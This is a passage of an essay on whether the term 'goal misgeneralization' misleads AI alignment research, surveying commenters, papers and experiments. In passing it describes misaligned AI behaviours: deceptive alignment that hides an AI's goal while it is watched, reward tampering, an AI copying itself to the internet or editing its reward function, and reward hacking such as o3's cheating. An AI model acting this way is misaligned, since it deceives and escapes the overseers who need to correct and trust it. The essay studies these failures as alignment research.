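Another commenter saw the wrong-concept case as a special case of the mixed-goals case, in which the mixture may contain only one goal. They wondered what it would mean to get an AI to care about one concept in particular before anyone knows how to give it a goal of their choosing. Developers might be able to guarantee that it has one clean goal without controlling which, but what counts as one goal depends on the concepts people use to describe it. For example, happiness can be described as one thing or as a balance of pleasure,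 company and a sense of purpose, and an AI that pursued the right balance would be just what its designers wanted.

This is a good objection to dividing the cases into two sharply separate kinds, but a difference of degree can still affect which remedy to choose. If an AI's concept of happiness is nearly right, hard examples might correct it, as Armstrong's team hoped smiling faces labelled "SAD" would. If the AI cares about energy and memory, the same examples might only shift the balance between its drives. Soares's diamond example partly answers the question about caring for one concept, because the problem remains even when the concept is easy to define.

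Commenters disagreed about how to apply the older terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". One matched the wrong-concept case to outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right objective, and the mixed-goals case to inner alignment, the problem of getting the AI to adopt that objective. A second called both cases outer misalignment and compared the mixed goals to the Allies in the Second World War, who worked together until they had defeated the Nazis and then settled into a different balance. The first commenter replied that an AI that always finds the apple in the lower right corner of a labyrinth learns to go to that corner, and called this an inner alignment failure.

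Another commenter pointed to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and his co-authors, which had a finer classification of the ways a model can merely look aligned in training. The mixed-goals case resembled the paper's "side-effect alignment", in which a model pursuing something else happens to produce the right result. The wrong-concept case was harder to classify, because it seemed to depend on whether people on opiates really are happy. The commenter recalled that Ngo had openly wanted to tidy up that "zoo" of categories, and thought that some distinctions may have been lost as a result. If so, the lumping that Soares noticed was partly a deliberate simplification.

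One commenter rejected much of the thinking behind the post, including the idea of a pivotal act, but agreed that failures with different causes shouldn't share one name. The commenter especially wanted to distinguish deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goal during training, from goal misgeneralization.

### Knowing and caring

The commenter who thought the wrong-concept case was a special case also questioned whether lumping the two cases together does the harm Soares feared. In the commenter's view, people who say a smarter AI will know what we mean by happiness miss the more basic fact that an AI can know something without caring about it, rather than confusing two kinds of failure. Someone could tell Soares's two cases apart and still make this mistake about both.

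This is the most damaging reply to Soares's practical argument, and his own post supports it. He answers the "skill issue" view by separating what an AI understands from what it pursues, and he needs only the wrong-concept case to make the point.

Ngo and colleagues explain the same gap while keeping the term "goal misgeneralization". They describe an agent with one learned model that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. Better predictions would probably make the agent more competent in new situations. But if the scoring model is biased, better predictions can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong thing. In later revisions of their paper, they also reject the idea that a highly capable model will understand what its developers wanted and adopt it. They argue that the training algorithm, rather than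 the model, selects the model's goals, and that it selects for low error and for features such as simplicity, neither of which guarantees that a goal is one people want.

Soares could still say that "misgeneralization" encourages the confusion, since it sounds like an error and people expect smarter systems to make fewer errors. "Malgeneralization" would avoid that suggestion. But someone who believes that understanding people's wishes leads an AI to share them could just as easily expect a smarter AI to stop malgeneralizing.

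## Whether the word has misled research, 2023 to 2026

The term stayed in use despite the objection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and many colleagues at Google DeepMind still named goal misgeneralization and specification gaming as the two sources of misalignment. In April 2025 Byrnes said he might switch to "malgeneralization", but he was still writing "goal misgeneralization" two months later in *Foom & Doom 2*. If the word has done harm, the harm should show in how people explain the problem, which dangers they dismiss or what experiments they run.

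### How people have explained it since

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour, as an AI learning a goal that makes it act as intended during training and safety testing, but not once people use it. It then restates this as a claim about the AI's internals, that its "internal representation of its goal" doesn't match the goal its developers used in training. The two definitions aren't equivalent, because the CoinRun agent satisfies the first whether or not it represents a goal. Mindermann worked on both this paper and the one by Ngo and colleagues, which also mixes the two by placing a behavioural definition in a chapter on internally represented goals.

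Bengio and colleagues also count reward tampering, in which an AI seizes control of whatever delivers its rewards, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. They compare it to training a bear cub with fish. The cub behaves well to get the fish, but the grown bear realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI may get no chance to tamper during training, but it may later work out where its rewards came from and act on that once it can. Bengio and colleagues call this misgeneralization because people wanted the AI to learn their goals and it learned something else. Yet they also argue that tampering is the "uniquely *correct*" way for the AI to generalize.

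"Mis" and "correct" don't contradict each other here, because "mis" is relative to what people intended and "correct" is relative to the rewards the AI received. But readers have to notice the change of standard for themselves, which is the kind of confusion Joe expected the word to cause. Since the bear takes the fish whatever the behavior is called, the confusion doesn't seem to have damaged the argument.

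The YouTube channel Rational Animations opens its explainer on goal misgeneralization with evolution, and tells viewers that they are an example. Soares thought the word fitted this case worst, but the script gets the facts right. It explains that no gene makes people think hard about having as many children as possible, and that evolution instead gave them many separate drives, such as a taste for sweetness, that used to correlate with having children. Viewers would not conclude from this that our ancestors were pursuing genetic fitness.

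The script later makes a mistake in defining an agent as having "goal robustness" if the goal it is trying to pursue stays the same in different environments. By that definition, the CoinRun agent has goal robustness, because it tried to go right both in training and afterwards, even though going right no longer led to the coin. The definition makes it sound as if the agent had wanted the coin and then stopped, which is close to the mental picture Soares warned about. Still, the word "malgeneralization" wouldn't have prevented this mistake, which comes from the older idea that capabilities generalize and goals don't. Taken literally, that idea is false of CoinRun, because the agent's goal carried over to the new environment.

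Some researchers now apply "misgeneralization" to most safety failures. They reason that developers presumably wouldn't release a system that misbehaved in training, so if it misbehaves later, the cause is probably some difference between training and deployment. Even an AI that deliberately deceives its developers fits this description, because the difference is that nobody is watching any more. Researchers like this broad usage because they can test behaviour directly, while an AI's "true goal" is hard to observe and may not exist.

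This deliberately lumps together far more than Soares complained of, and the remedy that goes with it may not need his distinction. The remedy is to train agents to notice unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or stop. An AI that checks with someone before putting people in cells is safer whether it has a warped concept of happiness or no interest in happiness. But the AI has to be willing to ask, and it has to notice that something has changed. In tests on CoinRun and a maze game, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did worse than a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on one level. Presumably a level with the coin moved looks too much like any other level.

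Byrnes has made a more specific charge, that the concept leads researchers to look for trouble in the wrong places. In *Foom & Doom 2* he considers AIs that go on learning as they act. Such an AI picks plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, and the estimate may be wrong for a new kind of plan. But once the AI has carried out the plan, the real reward corrects the estimate, and that kind of plan is no longer new. Byrnes therefore thinks that goal misgeneralization matters for these AIs in only two situations:

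- The action is irreversible, so the correction comes too late. Examples are an AI that edits its own reward function or sends a copy of itself out onto the internet.
- The AI deliberately avoids the experience that would correct it, much as people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

He says researchers who work on language models often assume the problem matters in many other situations because they are used to systems that developers train first and release afterwards. That may be a fair criticism of anyone planning for the AIs he has in mind, but separating training from release is accurate for a model whose training has stopped. He also objects to the word "generalization", whereas Soares objected to the prefix "mis".

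### The "skill issue" view after GPT-4

Soares feared that people would see how well language models grasp human concepts and conclude that the danger was fading. Later in 2023, Matthew Barnett, who had objected to the term "mesa-optimizer" four years earlier, made an argument that many readers took to mean this. He recalled that around 2015, people who worried about AI tended to imagine developers giving a general AI one explicit goal, such as making paperclips. The goal would be subtly flawed, and the AI would follow it literally, with catastrophic results. Barnett pointed out that language models, by contrast, usually do what people mean when they ask for help.

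Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting human values into its preferences rather than its picture of the world. Barnett felt that this missed his point, which was that the models act on what people mean as well as understanding it. He had not argued that MIRI expected AIs to be bad at English. A year later he still stood by the argument but thought his careless wording had made it easy to misread.

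Ambiguous language did confuse this debate, but the word "misgeneralization" contributed little. Barnett was criticizing the argument from *misspecification*, and "specifying" human values can mean either writing them down or getting an AI to act on them. GPT-4 is impressive evidence that the first is feasible, but the two sides disagreed about how much it shows about the second.

Byrnes's account of the same change in opinion also leaves out "misgeneralization". He says that after ChatGPT appeared, worrying about specification gaming became unfashionable, "almost a joke", because people could see for themselves that a chatbot asked about paperclips gives normal, helpful advice.

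He also explains why knowing and caring are harder to separate in language models than Soares's argument suggests. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of human text, and it outputs what it predicts. If it learns what a kind person would say, it says that. By contrast, a person who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some (or want to fit in). Byrnes expects future AIs to get their desires from rewards, so that everything they learn about human wishes will only be information to them, like the location of the queue.

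To show how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation, Byrnes guesses at the chance that it outputs a correct proof of a difficult theorem. The chance might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. On those figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance rises. The numbers are invented, and Byrnes says the pattern may not last if the final kind of training keeps growing. But if he is broadly right, the "skill issue" view is more reasonable for a model that mostly imitates people and less reasonable the more its developers select for results, whichever term researchers use.

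Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a general audience in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AIs built with anything like current methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that merely happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training, and that humans would find such an AI's favourite world almost worthless. This is the mixed-goals case on a larger scale. The "skill issue" reply hardly applies to it, because the AI has no nearly correct concept of happiness that greater intelligence could fix.

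Critics of the book have mostly challenged its other steps. One objection is that catastrophe doesn't follow even if the drives are strange. An image classifier can label a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, which shows that it processes images very differently from people, yet it may be reliable on ordinary photographs. Likewise, an AI with odd motives will do odd things in some situations, but someone still has to show that these include the situations that matter and that the AI would seize power in them. This seems to be a gap in the argument, at least if the argument rests on strangeness alone, and it would exist even if nobody had coined the term "goal misgeneralization".

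### What experiments can tell apart

In 2023 *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* described the evidence for goal misgeneralization as still "reasonably speculative". The demonstrations it drew on used test situations very different from the training ones, so they provided little evidence about realistic settings. The review also argued, as partial reassurance, that if a system's capabilities tend to break down along with its goals, developers will probably notice and not release it.

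By 2026 researchers at Anthropic were studying how alignment training carries over in their own language models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in different ways and measured misbehaviour on a test made up of fictional dilemmas:

- Training a model to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma.
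- Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, and so did stories about AIs behaving well.
- Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve results on separate audits.

The first result bears on the argument about knowing and caring. Practice at explaining good conduct to others changed how the model itself behaved, so knowing and caring are at least connected in these models, roughly as Byrnes's account of imitation would predict. The result falls far short of showing that the connection would hold in a much more capable system, and the evidence on alignment training in general is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Jack Lindsey says that alignment training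 "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings don't distinguish between Soares's two cases. The model that trained on dilemmas like those in the test and then did no better in the audits would have the same scores in either case. It may have learned a concept of good conduct so narrow that it covers only such dilemmas, or it may have several competing drives whose balance the training changed only in familiar settings.

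A behavioural experiment could in principle do better at distinguishing a warped concept from competing drives. A model with a warped concept should go wrong on unclear cases even without an incentive to do so, while a model with competing drives should go wrong even on clear cases if the incentive is strong enough. This would work only if the model wasn't hiding its motives, and a real model could well fail in both ways. But the results would help developers choose a remedy, by showing whether to look for better examples of the concept or for whatever is competing with it.

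Even so, the word is hard to blame for the lack of such experiments. If researchers thought of misgeneralization as an error that would disappear in smarter models, they would have little reason to study it, but Anthropic's researchers are studying it and report that it persists.

### Suggestive names

In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the researcher Alex Turner made the broadest case that vocabulary distorts alignment research. He drew on an old memo, "Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity", which mocked programmers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. The memo advised them to call such a part G0034 instead and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something.

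Turner listed about two dozen terms that he thought imply conclusions nobody has argued for, including "agent", "power-seeking", "optimization pressure" and "inner goal". "Misgeneralization" is not on the list. His most important example is "reward", which sounds like something the AI wants but is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the AI. Whether the AI ends up wanting it is an open question. Turner also made a stronger claim, that much of the case for AI accident risk consists of "subtle word games".

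One commenter agreed that the terms are misleading but thought that this was poor evidence for the stronger claim. Turner thought that a well-known case for AI risk by the researcher Ajeya Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward". The commenter answered that the argument would still stand if "thing that resulted in reinforcement" replaced the word. Another commenter suggested criticizing arguments rather than vocabulary, because if a term has led someone to a false conclusion, it should be possible to spell out what the term means and point to the step that fails.

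Turner replied that this was how he had reached his view. He had noticed words he thought were bad, talked to the people using them and found corresponding mistakes in their reasoning. He said new researchers suffer most, and estimated that he had lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions, roughly a year and a half of full-time work. A third commenter accepted that only a handful of people understand the arguments well enough to avoid these mistakes, but thought a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its average work.

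Replacing the word is a good test, and Zack M. Davis had in effect already tried it with "misgeneralization" in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. When Simplicia says "misgeneralization", Doomimir objects that the danger comes from *correct* generalization leading to something people don't want. She offers "mal-generalization" and he accepts, but they go on disagreeing. Simplicia says that the CoinRun failure is unsurprising given how the agent was trained, and that moving the coin in a few percent of levels fixes it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure in advance, as she would have to with a powerful AI. Davis wrote both parts, and both characters are experts of a sort, so the dialogue can't show how the old word affects a beginner.

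Seth Herd also called the word a misnomer, in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), but for a different reason. He thought it implies that the AI made a mistake, when the developer more likely made one in choosing the training data. He still used the word when describing how a helpful AI might start to reason about what its goals really are. The AI might decide that being harmless means forcing humans to be safe, which is a wrong-concept failure. Or it might decide that its habits imply many different goals in different contexts and try to merge them, which is closer to the mixed-goals case. Herd groups both under "misgeneralization", as Soares said people do, but describes each clearly enough that readers can tell them apart.

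Other terms do worse on the replacement test. "Reward hacking", for example, implies much more about causes than "misgeneralization" does. Byrnes objected to using it for o3's cheating because it implies a cause, whereas someone who just says "cheating" still has to find out whether that cause was at work. Others in the discussion pointed out that Anthropic had traced similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training, and that OpenAI had suggested something similar. This made Byrnes more sympathetic to the claim about o3's training, but not to the phrase. One commenter advised him to give up labels for a while and describe each failure directly, which is roughly what Soares did with his two AIs.

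No published study seems to have measured whether "misgeneralization" has changed what researchers believe or work on. The closest thing to a measurement is Turner's figure of 3,000 hours, which is one person's estimate and concerns other words. A small experiment would be easy to run. Someone could explain CoinRun to two groups of newcomers, using "misgeneralization" with one and "malgeneralization" with the other, then ask both what the agent wanted during training and whether a smarter agent would have gone for the coin.
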